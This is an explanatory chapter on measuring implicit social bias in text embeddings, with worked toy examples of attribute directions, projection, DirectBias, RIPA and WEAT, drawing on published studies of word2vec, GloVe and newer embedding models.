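# Measuring Implicit Bias in Text Embeddings with Sensitive-Attribute Directions

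## Embeddings, similarity and what it means for a concept to lean

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a computer model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a document. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so a program can compare meanings by measuring how close two vectors are. Since 2016 researchers have used the same measurements to look for social stereotypes. For example, they check whether the vector for "nurse", a word whose definition does not mention gender, lies closer to the vector for "woman" than to the vector for "man". If it does, they often call the result implicit bias. The result is harder to interpret than to calculate, and its meaning depends a good deal on where the vectors came from.

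### From text to vector

The early bias tests used static embeddings, which hold one fixed vector for each word, so "bank" has the same vector whether the writer meant a river bank or a lender. Word2vec and GloVe, the best-known methods for making them, learn from which words occur near which others in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

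A contextual model computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, using the sentence around it. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors vary in the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The test material included a sentence about a panda dog running on the road and another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. A static embedding gives "dog" the same vector in both, whereas the contextual models gave the same word different vectors in different sentences, with larger differences in later layers. After a correction for the similarity that all words in these models share, a single fixed direction accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors, on average. These models are old, but with newer contextual models, too, researchers have to choose a sentence and a layer to get a specific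 vector for a word such as "nurse".

The embedding models behind current search systems add a step called pooling. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), a transformer network computes a contextual vector for each token, and pooling merges these into one vector of fixed length. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages the token vectors and passes the average through a final layer that outputs 3,072 numbers. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an end-of-text marker and keeps only the marker's vector from the last layer, which has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model. It also puts an instruction describing the task before a search query but not before the documents, so the same words can get different vectors as a query and as a document.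 Averaging is the simplest choice and seems to be a good one, since it beat a pooling method with many more trainable parameters in a comparison reported in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025).

Training determines which texts an embedding places close together. Word2vec and GloVe put words near each other when they appear in similar contexts. Lee and colleagues trained a model on pairs of texts, such as a title and a passage from the web, so that the two texts in a pair had more similar vectors than texts from different pairs. Neither procedure separates the regularities a user wants from those a user doesn't. If stories about nurses mention women more often than men, the model can learn that pattern like any other. Different models can also learn different kinds of closeness. Baidya found that models trained to match sentences of similar meaning did badly at matching questions to the passages that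 answer them. A result from one embedding may therefore not hold for another, and someone has to check whether it does.

### Length, angle and projection

The norm of a vector is its length. For a vector *v* made up of *d* numbers:

$$\|v\| = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2}$$

A unit vector is a vector of norm 1. Dividing any nonzero vector by its norm gives a unit vector with the same direction.

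To get the inner product of two vectors, multiply them number by number and add up the results:

$$u \cdot v = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_d v_d$$

The inner product mixes two things, how nearly the vectors point the same way and how long they are. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For unit vectors, it equals the inner product. Bolukbasi and colleagues followed common practice and scaled every word vector to length 1 before measuring anything.

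The projection of *v* along a direction *u* is the signed length of the part of *v* that lies along *u*:

$$\text{proj}_u(v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|}$$

A negative projection means that *v* points to the opposite side. Unlike cosine, projection depends on the length of *v*, so doubling every number in *v* doubles the projection but leaves the cosine unchanged. Whether this is desirable depends on what the length of a word's vector reflects.

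### A lean between two terms

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for the logic. Take three made-up unit vectors:

- man = (0.8, 0.6)
- woman = (0.8, −0.6)
- nurse = (0.96, −0.28)

"Man" and "woman" have the same first number, which can stand for whatever the two words share (both refer to adult humans, for a start). They differ only in the sign of the second. Since all three vectors have length 1, the cosines are just inner products:

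cos(nurse, woman) = 0.96 × 0.8 + (−0.28) × (−0.6) = 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936

cos(nurse, man) = 0.96 × 0.8 + (−0.28) × 0.6 = 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.600

On its own, a cosine of 0.936 between "nurse" and "woman" shows nothing about gender. Most of it, 0.768, comes from the first number in each vector, which contributes the same amount when "nurse" is compared with "man". Bolukbasi and colleagues make this point about real vectors, where "nurse" is close to "woman" but also somewhat close to "man" because all of them are humans. They argue that the difference between the two distances suggests bias.

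Two more invented vectors make it plainer how little a single cosine can show. Both have a cosine of 0.800 with "woman":

| Concept | Cosine with man | Cosine with woman | Lean towards woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (0.96, −0.28) | 0.600 | 0.936 | 0.336 |
| a concept at (1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| a concept at (0.28, −0.96) | −0.352 | 0.800 | 1.152 |

The concepts at (1, 0) and (0.28, −0.96) have the same score in the "woman" column, although the first is exactly between the two gender words and the second is far to one side. The difference between the columns separates them. This difference is the lean, or how much higher a concept scores with one group's terms than with another's. For "nurse", the lean is 0.336 towards "woman". The projection of "nurse" along the second axis, −0.28, also shows a lean towards "woman". In real embeddings, an attribute direction serves as that axis.

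A single cosine similarity can also mislead because even random pairs of words can score highly. Ethayarajh found that in the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an almost perfect cosine similarity on average, so 0.936 might be a low score in a space like that.

A lean is only worth testing for when the word's definition does not already imply it. "Brother" is closer to "man" than to "woman", and should be. Bolukbasi and colleagues separate gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", from gender-neutral ones, such as "flight attendant" and "shoes". In this sense, a neutral concept is a word or phrase whose definition does not mention the attribute under test. Neutral concepts are compared with sensitive terms, which name or mark a demographic group, such as "woman", "older", or a first name that readers link to one group. *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses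 "gender-neutral" differently, for concepts that carry no stereotype, such as swimming and a coffee shop, and these serve as a baseline. By that usage, an occupation with a strong stereotype is not neutral, even if its definition does not mention gender.

Counting neighbouring words can misjudge which way a concept leans, because writers tend to leave the expected gender unstated. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a simple count would make nursing a male occupation. The vector for "nurse" was still closer to "female" than to "male", because it draws on far more of the surrounding text than that one phrase.

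The comparison also works with whole sentences and with the roles reversed. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) takes neutral sentences about social groups and measures whether their vectors are closer to those of praise ("This person is trustworthy.") or criticism ("This person is unreliable.").

A lean is different from discrimination. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) defines gender bias as systematic negative treatment that targets people because of their gender. A gap of 0.336 between two cosines is not treatment, and it may accurately reflect who does which job, but it starts to matter when a system acts on it.

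### Where embeddings are used

Many systems act on embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues list web search, question answering and recommendation among the applications. In the usual arrangement, as Baidya describes it, a system computes vectors for its documents in advance, computes one for the query when it arrives, and returns the few documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Often a language model then writes an answer from those documents. Embedding models are also covering a growing range of material. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a model that places text, images, video, audio and documents in a single space. In October, Dua and Schechter Vera (2026) followed with an open multimodal model, described in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, for applications where privacy is the priority.

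Recruitment is the obvious worry. Bolukbasi and colleagues already listed CV parsing among the uses of word embeddings in 2016, and matching CVs to a job is the same operation as search, with the advertisement as the query. They describe a hypothetical search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory has 127 student pages that differ only in the names. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, it would rank John's page above Mary's. Even a slight lean could determine who makes a short list when candidates are nearly tied, because a ranking depends only on order. The example does not show whether gaps of this kind change real decisions, which is an empirical question.

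### The word "implicit"

The term "implicit bias" comes from psychology. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which is meant to measure attitudes that people do not report and may not know they have. A participant sorts words by pressing a left or a right key. They first sort names from two groups, such as flowers and insects, and then sort pleasant and unpleasant words. Next, the two tasks alternate on the same two keys, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. After some practice with the flower and insect keys swapped, the participant repeats the combined task with insects and pleasant words on one key. The difference in speed between the two pairings is the measure of association. White participants who described themselves as unprejudiced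 were nonetheless faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words.

Psychologists have long disagreed about what the test measures. The traditional view is that it measures a hidden personal attitude. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe growing support for the view that people learn the statistical regularities of their surroundings, and that frequently paired ideas come to mind together whether or not the person endorses the pairing. On this view, people and word vectors are more comparable than they seem, since a static embedding is roughly a compressed record of which words appear together.

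In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the IAT to word embeddings as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They reused the psychologists' word lists and replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, an analogy they state as an assumption. They acknowledge that the analogy is incomplete because an embedding has no test subjects. It is roughly as if WEAT measured the average association across everyone who wrote the text, without showing how those people differ. Its scores are therefore not comparable with IAT scores, even where the labels match. Later tests keep the name but even less of the original method. The "Multi-Implicit Association Test" in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) subtracts an occupation's average cosine similarity with female words from its average with male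 words.

A bias is "implicit" in a model when the representation contains an association, which the model's output need never state. For example, a model can place the vector for "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man" and never produce a sentence saying that nurses are women. This is a weaker sense of "implicit" than the one applied to people, because a vector has no attitudes, conscious or unconscious, and no self-report for them to contradict.

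Research on chatbots uses "implicit bias" to mean bias that shows up in answers to indirect questions. Apsel and Jones gave language models lists of words and had them attach a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" to each, then scored the stereotyped pairings on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.589 across fifteen stereotypes in its standard mode and 0.181 with reasoning switched on, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning made almost no difference (0.519 against 0.491). Because the score can fall by two thirds without any retraining, it measures behaviour under particular conditions rather than where the vectors lie.

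Even for static word vectors, the label "implicit" is open to dispute. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that a WEAT score reflects both explicit and implicit bias. This seems right, because a large corpus contains outright assertions that women make better nurses alongside thousands of passing mentions of a nurse as "she", and both shape the same vector.

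## Building an attribute direction and projecting concepts onto it

An attribute direction is a vector that runs from one group's terms towards another's. Projecting a concept onto it gives the concept's lean as a single number. The simplest way to build one is to take two words and subtract. With the invented vectors for "man", "woman" and "nurse" from the previous section:

woman − man = (0.8, −0.6) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0, −1.2)

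The first number, which stood for whatever the two words share, has cancelled out. Dividing by the length, 1.2, gives the unit direction (0, −1), and the projection of "nurse" onto it is:

0.96 × 0 + (−0.28) × (−1) = 0.28

So "nurse" leans 0.28 towards "woman". Comparing cosines gave 0.336 for the same three vectors. The two figures are consistent because, for unit vectors, the difference between the cosines equals the projection multiplied by the length of the difference vector, and 0.28 × 1.2 = 0.336. Dividing by that length makes results from different word pairs easier to compare, because otherwise a pair of terms that lie far apart would inflate every concept's lean.

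Bolukbasi and colleagues began this way with "she" and "he". They preferred the pronouns to "woman" and "man" because pronouns are frequent and have fewer other meanings. When they projected a list of occupations onto the she–he axis, homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were nearest "she", and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were nearest "he".

To test whether people would recognise this ordering, the researchers asked ten US crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, where 1 means an identical order. This is moderate agreement, and many individual occupations could still be out of place. When the researchers repeated the projection in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, the resulting ordering had a correlation of 0.81 with the word2vec one, so the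 pattern is not specific to Google News or word2vec. But the embeddings agreed with each other better than the word2vec one agreed with people, so consistency between embeddings is weak evidence that either has captured what people mean by a stereotype.

### Ten pairs and one principal component

A single word pair gives an unreliable direction. "Man" can also be an exclamation, a verb (to man the station) or a word for people in general, and "grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt from a new rule. Pairs also carry their own stereotypes, and chance variation in the word counts adds noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs. Four were general words for people (woman–man, girl–boy, female–male and gal–guy), three were pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two were family terms (mother–father and daughter–son), and the last was a pair of first names, Mary–John.

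They first tested each pair on words that crowd workers had suggested, some gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and others by stereotype, such as "sewing". A pair classified a word as female if the word's vector was closer to the female member of the pair. Even pairs that look interchangeable captured somewhat different things. She–he classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones correctly, compared with 75% and 87% for Mary–John and 84% and 75% for female–male.

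The ten difference vectors are not parallel, so the researchers needed a way to extract what they have in common. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If *d*₁ to *d*₁₀ are the differences, the first component is the unit vector *g* that makes the squared projections of the differences as large as possible in total:

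$$g = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{10} (u \cdot d_i)^2$$

Standard PCA first subtracts the average of the data. If ten differences all run from male to female, their average does too, so subtracting it would remove the direction the researcher wants to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid this problem by centring each pair of words on its own midpoint. The two words then sit on opposite sides of zero, each half the difference away from it, which preserves the direction the pairs share.

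The first component accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other. For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on sets of ten random vectors, and the share of variance fell gradually from one component to the next. They concluded that the first component, *g*, captures gender in the embedding.

A recent recheck supports a weaker version of that conclusion. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) analysed gender pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a third static method, and reports that the first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. One direction clearly dominates, but about half of the variation between male and female terms lies outside it. Some of that half is surely noise and some may be gender information that *g* misses, but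 the variance figures alone can't separate the two.

Comparing concepts' projections onto *g* is safer than relying on the sign of a single projection, because zero is not necessarily neutral. When *g* comes from one pair of unit vectors, zero is exactly halfway between the two words, but when it is built from ten pairs, zero need not be halfway for any of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both had projections on the female side of *g*, with "female" further out. They guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" might be responsible. Since even "male" has a small positive projection, such a projection is poor evidence that a word is female rather than neutral.

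### Direct bias

To summarise a whole embedding in one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues take a set *N* of words that should be neutral and average their cosines with *g*, ignoring the sign:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measurement is. With *c* = 1, each word counts in proportion to its cosine, so "nurse" in the toy example would contribute 0.28. With *c* = 2 it would contribute only 0.078, because squaring shrinks small numbers. With *c* = 0, any overlap with *g* counts as 1. The researchers suggest that this might suit settings like college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. But almost every real vector overlaps a little with any direction, so at *c* = 0 nearly every embedding would get the maximum score.

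For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, DirectBias with *c* = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The score looks less striking when compared with chance, because random vectors in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, and the occupations scored a little under twice that. This comparison is rough, since word vectors are not spread out evenly. The ordering of the occupations is better evidence of a pattern, but DirectBias discards both the ordering and the sign. An embedding in which every occupation leaned male could therefore have the same score as one in which half leaned male and half female.

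DirectBias also measures only what lies along *g*. When Kresin and colleagues subtracted the first component from every vector, direct bias fell almost to zero in all three embeddings. This drop was almost guaranteed because the score is a projection onto the gender direction. WEAT scores, which compare average cosines, did not follow the same pattern.

### Indirect bias

Gender can also affect the similarity between two supposedly neutral words. To illustrate this, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "softball" and "football", as though it were an attribute direction. Receptionist, waitress and registered nurse were among the five occupations at the softball end, and businessman was near the football end. Receptionists have no obvious connection with softball, so the researchers suspected that "receptionist" and "softball" were close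 because both words have female associations.

To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they split each unit vector *w* into a part along *g* and a remainder:

$$w = w_g + w_\perp, \qquad w_g = (w \cdot g)\,g$$

They then compare the similarity of two words before and after removing the gender part, with the remainders scaled back to length 1:

$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \dfrac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w \cdot v}$$

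If two words have a similarity of 0.50, and removing the gender component lowers it to 0.20, β is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. For similarity to softball, β was 67% for receptionist, 38% for homemaker and 35% for waitress. For similarity to football, it was 31% for businessman. Pitcher, the most extreme occupation on the softball side, had a β of −1%, meaning its similarity to softball rose slightly when the gender component was removed. Footballer and football had a β of 2%, even though both words lean strongly male.

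These last two cases are reassuring, because the games themselves explain why a pitcher is linked with softball and a footballer with football. Bolukbasi and colleagues make the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male and are similar for good reason. Still, β depends on how well *g* captures gender. If *g* includes something besides gender, β will include its effect too, and the effect of any part of gender that *g* misses will be mistaken for legitimate similarity. The ratio also becomes unstable when the original similarity is close to zero.

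### Other ways to build the direction

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that the first component from PCA can point in entirely the wrong direction. In a version of their example with simple numbers, group A has two terms, at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their partners in group C are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The differences between partners are (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). Both have a horizontal entry of −2, so the horizontal axis separates the groups. But the squared vertical entries add up to 32 and the squared horizontal ones to only 8, so the first component is the vertical axis.

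DirectBias then gets the scores backwards. It gives the maximum score of 1 to a word on the vertical axis, which is equally similar to the two groups, and 0 to a word on the horizontal axis, which has the largest possible difference in similarity to them. This happens because squaring makes differences of +4 and −4 reinforce each other. Averaging the differences instead cancels the vertical entries and gives (−2, 0), the correct axis.

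The example is contrived, and pairs such as she–he and woman–man agree far better than these two, but the problem does seem to arise in practice. *The SAME score* (2022) compares DirectBias with a similar score that uses the average of the pair differences instead of the first component. DirectBias did significantly worse at matching separate measures of bias in a range of language models.

Averaging is the standard method in the social sciences. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) used it to study how English-language books depicted social class over the twentieth century. For affluence, they collected 42 word pairs from thesauruses, such as rich–poor and priceless–worthless, scaled the word vectors to length 1, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. They call directions built this way "cultural dimensions". Golf and tennis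 fell on the rich side, boxing and camping on the poor side, and baseball near the middle.

The researchers checked the dimensions against a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, from "steak" to "opera", for class, gender and race. In the Google News embedding, projections correlated with the ratings at 0.88 for gender, 0.75 for race and 0.58 for class. An embedding trained on recent books did much worse on race, at 0.27. One likely reason is that "black" and "white" are also colours, so the race dimension may partly measure colour. The researchers had converted the books to lower case, which merged "Black" with "black" and left them with five pairs for race instead of seven.

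Affluence dimensions built from a single pair had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the class ratings. The correlation rose as Kozlowski and colleagues added pairs, but changed little between 10 and 40 pairs.

In later work on language models, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, added a step. They scale each difference to length 1 before averaging:

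$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{x_j - y_j}{\|x_j - y_j\|}$$

One study scaled the difference between the words in each pair to the same length before averaging, so that every pair counted equally. In a plain average, pairs whose words lie farther apart count for more. The study used ten pairs for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, on the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models store for individual tokens. Correlations with human ratings of 301 words ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar average of ten differences inside two Llama models. This also required choosing a layer, and meaning was clearest about 30% of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one.

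A third option is to average each group's terms and subtract one average from the other. When both groups have the same number of terms, this gives the same vector as the plain average of the pair differences, because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter. For the same reason, shuffling the pairs doesn't change the vector. Kozlowski and colleagues tried both variations in 2019 and found almost the same results. The small differences they report presumably come from rescaling at some step or from which pairs they sampled.

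Group averages are especially useful when the terms have no natural partners. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) estimated a direction for grammatical gender in Spanish and French. The Spanish words for "moon" (feminine) and "sun" (masculine), for example, are not versions of the same word. They averaged thousands of masculine and feminine nouns for objects, each placed in the same neutral sentence templates, and compared the result with directions from two classification methods, which look for the best boundary between the groups. The simple average was better at removing grammatical gender from nouns for objects while keeping the difference between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*. Their work also gives reason for caution when testing bias in these languages, since a direction from masculine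 to feminine words may reflect grammar as much as social stereotype.

| Construction | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One pair | The two words differ only in the attribute |
| First principal component | The attribute is what varies most across the pair differences |
| Average of pair differences | Each pair's peculiarities cancel out in the average |
| Average of differences scaled to length 1 | As above, and every pair is equally informative |
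| Difference of group averages | The groups match, on average, in everything except the attribute |

Averaging does not remove an association that all the word pairs share. If the female terms in a set are also more domestic than the male ones, the resulting direction will partly represent domesticity. Attributes also overlap in the language itself. In the books from 1900 to 1909 that Kozlowski and colleagues studied, "perfume" and "jewels" were among the nouns furthest towards affluence, and both were also strongly feminine. In the 2025 experiments, moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two attributes' directions. A concept's projection onto a gender direction may therefore partly reflect another attribute with a similar direction.

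### RIPA and the length of a word vector

All the scores so far ignore how long a concept's vector is. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that this discards information, and propose a score that keeps it. Their relational inner product association (RIPA) is the inner product of a word's original vector *w*, not scaled to length 1, with a unit attribute direction *b*:

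$$\text{RIPA}(w) = w \cdot b$$

The direction is again the first principal component of the pair differences. With only one pair, *x* and *y*, the direction is their difference divided by its length. Scores can range from minus to plus the length of *w*.

The argument for keeping the vectors' original lengths is based on how word2vec is trained. In skip-gram with negative sampling, the version studied, each word has both a word vector and a "context" vector. Training pushes the inner product of one word's vector and another's context vector towards their pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus a constant. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Changing the vectors' lengths changes the inner products, so they no longer match these statistics of the text.

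The link with PMI gives RIPA a concrete meaning. Write *p*(*w*|*x*) for the probability of finding *w* near *x*. Subtracting the PMI of *w* with *y* from its PMI with *x* cancels the constant and the overall frequency of *w*, leaving the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{PMI}(x, w) - \text{PMI}(y, w) = \log \frac{p(w|x)}{p(w|y)}$$

If each context vector is the usual vector multiplied by a constant λ, it follows that:

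$$\text{RIPA}(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda\,\|x - y\|} \log \frac{p(w|x)}{p(w|y)}$$

If "nurse" is twice as likely to appear near "woman" as near "man", its score is a fixed multiple of log 2, and if it is equally likely to appear near both, its score is 0. None of the cosine scores translates as directly into facts about the text.

This reading holds only if there is a single defining pair, the constant λ exists, and the vectors reproduce the PMI values without error. GloVe learns extra terms for each word that complicate the formula. The transformer models behind current embeddings do not learn by compressing a table of word counts, so the derivation does not cover them. A researcher can still compute *w* · *b* for such a model, but the projection has no guaranteed meaning in terms of probabilities.

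Even for word2vec, a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce every PMI value. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the effect of this shortfall by training vectors on Wikipedia and comparing each word's actual score with the score it would have if the vectors matched the text perfectly. They averaged over the same ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. Negative scores indicate a female association, and the last three rows give the average absolute score.

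| Word or group | Expected from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition or otherwise appropriately | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 random neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

"Nurse" is more than five times as female in the embedding as it is when measured by its direct neighbours in the text. Random neutral words barely change on average, although individual words move in either direction. The researchers attribute the amplification to stereotyped words sharing many neighbours with the terms for one gender, even if they seldom appear beside those terms. Some stereotyped words don't follow this pattern, such as "doctor", which became less gendered, and "architect", which switched from one gender to the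 other.

The exact multiple for "nurse" is uncertain because Ethayarajh and colleagues had to assume values for λ and for a second constant, which stands in for the distance between the paired words, to calculate the expected scores. Other values would rescale the whole column of expected scores. The contrast between the groups is more reliable because the same constants apply to every word. The close match for neutral words also suggests that the assumed values are about right. The result means that a word2vec embedding exaggerates some of the associations that bias tests look for, rather than neutrally recording which words appear together.

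### Checking that the direction works

Projecting a concept onto a direction always produces a number, but that number is meaningless if the direction has failed to capture the attribute. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) proposes a simple check that projects the defining terms themselves to see whether the direction separates them. If "she", "mother" and "aunt" are mixed up with "he", "father" and "uncle", the projection of "nurse" is not a meaningful measure of gender bias.

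He measures the separation by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of female terms on the female side of a cutoff against the share of male terms on that side, as the cutoff moves along the direction. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen female term lies further towards the female end than a randomly chosen male term. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three female terms have projections of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, and three male terms have 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The female term has the higher projection in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

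Uriot treats any direction with an AUC below 0.8 as unusable, a threshold he chose from experience with a range of embedding models. He uses whichever principal component has the highest AUC instead of assuming that the first is the right one. In one multilingual model, a later component separated the gender terms. This fits the weakness Schröder and colleagues identified, since the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that divides the groups.

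The check is lenient because Uriot computes the AUC on the same terms that produced the direction, then picks the best of several candidates. For directions built by averaging, such a check would be almost useless. If one member of each of twenty pairs of random vectors with 1,000 numbers each were labelled "female", the average difference would separate the "female" vectors from the rest almost perfectly, because each vector contributes to the average and so points slightly towards its own end of the direction. PCA is less prone to this because it ignores which member of each pair is labelled "female". For either method, a fairer test would build the direction from some of the pairs and measure the AUC on the others.

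Uriot also found that two components often did significantly better than one, which suggests that a single line is too simple a model of some attributes. However, adding a second component loses the sign of the projection, which shows which group a concept leans towards. A projection onto a plane has only a length and an angle. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept RIPA to a single direction for this reason.

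## Comparing a concept's similarity to two sets of terms

A second family of tests skips the direction and works with similarities. The researcher averages a concept's cosine similarity with each of two sets of terms, then subtracts one average from the other. WEAT is the best-known test of this kind. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the published version of the 2016 draft, define the association of a word *w* with term sets *A* and *B* as:

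$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

This is the lean, computed with averages over several terms instead of single words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues preferred sets because single words are noisy, which is also why Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs.

We can try this on the toy vectors by adding she = (0.6, −0.8) and he = (0.6, 0.8). "Nurse" has cosines of 0.936 with "woman" and 0.800 with "she", which average 0.868. Its cosines with "man" and "he" are 0.600 and 0.352, which average 0.476. Its lean towards the female terms is therefore 0.868 − 0.476 = 0.392.

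### Two sets of concepts

The full test compares two equally large sets of concepts, *X* and *Y*. The test statistic is the sum of the leans in *X* minus the sum of the leans in *Y*. With *m* concepts in each set, that is:

$$\left[s(x_1, A, B) + \dots + s(x_m, A, B)\right] - \left[s(y_1, A, B) + \dots + s(y_m, A, B)\right]$$

Suppose *X* contains "nurse" and "librarian", with invented leans of 0.30 and 0.20 towards the female terms, and *Y* contains "engineer" and "pilot", with leans of −0.10 and −0.20. The leans sum to 0.50 for *X* and −0.30 for *Y*, so the statistic is 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80.

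A permutation test checks whether chance could easily produce such a value. The researcher pools the concepts, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a higher statistic than the original division. Four concepts allow only six divisions, and none gives a statistic above 0.80, so the p-value here is 0. This is weak evidence, because a division chosen at random has a one-in-six chance of giving the highest statistic. Eight concepts per set allow 12,870 divisions, enough to make a low p-value meaningful.

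The effect size is the difference between the two sets' average leans, divided by the standard deviation of all the leans together:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

In the example, the averages differ by 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.206, so the effect size is 1.94.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding trained on web pages and reproduced all eight of the IAT findings they tried. Five of them were:

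| Concepts | Terms | Concepts per set | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Maths, arts | Male, female | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

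Male and female names had the largest effect size but a much higher p-value than the European American and African American names, mostly because each set had 8 names instead of 32. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a larger effect size does not guarantee a more significant result. A low p-value suggests that the pattern does not come from a chance division of these particular words into sets, but it does not measure how many people share the association.

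### Scores for one concept or a whole list

Caliskan and colleagues also wanted a score for individual words, so that they could compare an occupation's lean with the share of women working in it. Their Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT) divides a word's lean by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the terms:

$$\text{WEFAT}(w) = \frac{s(w, A, B)}{\text{std}_{t \in A \cup B} \cos(w, t)}$$

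A linear regression then tests whether the scores predict the outside figure.

Because it divides by the standard deviation, WEFAT mostly measures how cleanly a word's similarities separate the two groups of terms. With only "woman" and "man" as terms, "nurse" has a lean of 0.336 and its two cosines have a standard deviation of 0.168, so its score is 2. The concept at (0.28, −0.96) leans more than three times as far, at 1.152, but its score is also 2. With one term on each side, WEFAT can show which group a word is closer to but not by how much. Adding "she" and "he" helps only a little. "Nurse" then scores 1.78 with a lean of 0.392, and the other concept scores 1.98 with a lean of 1.344.

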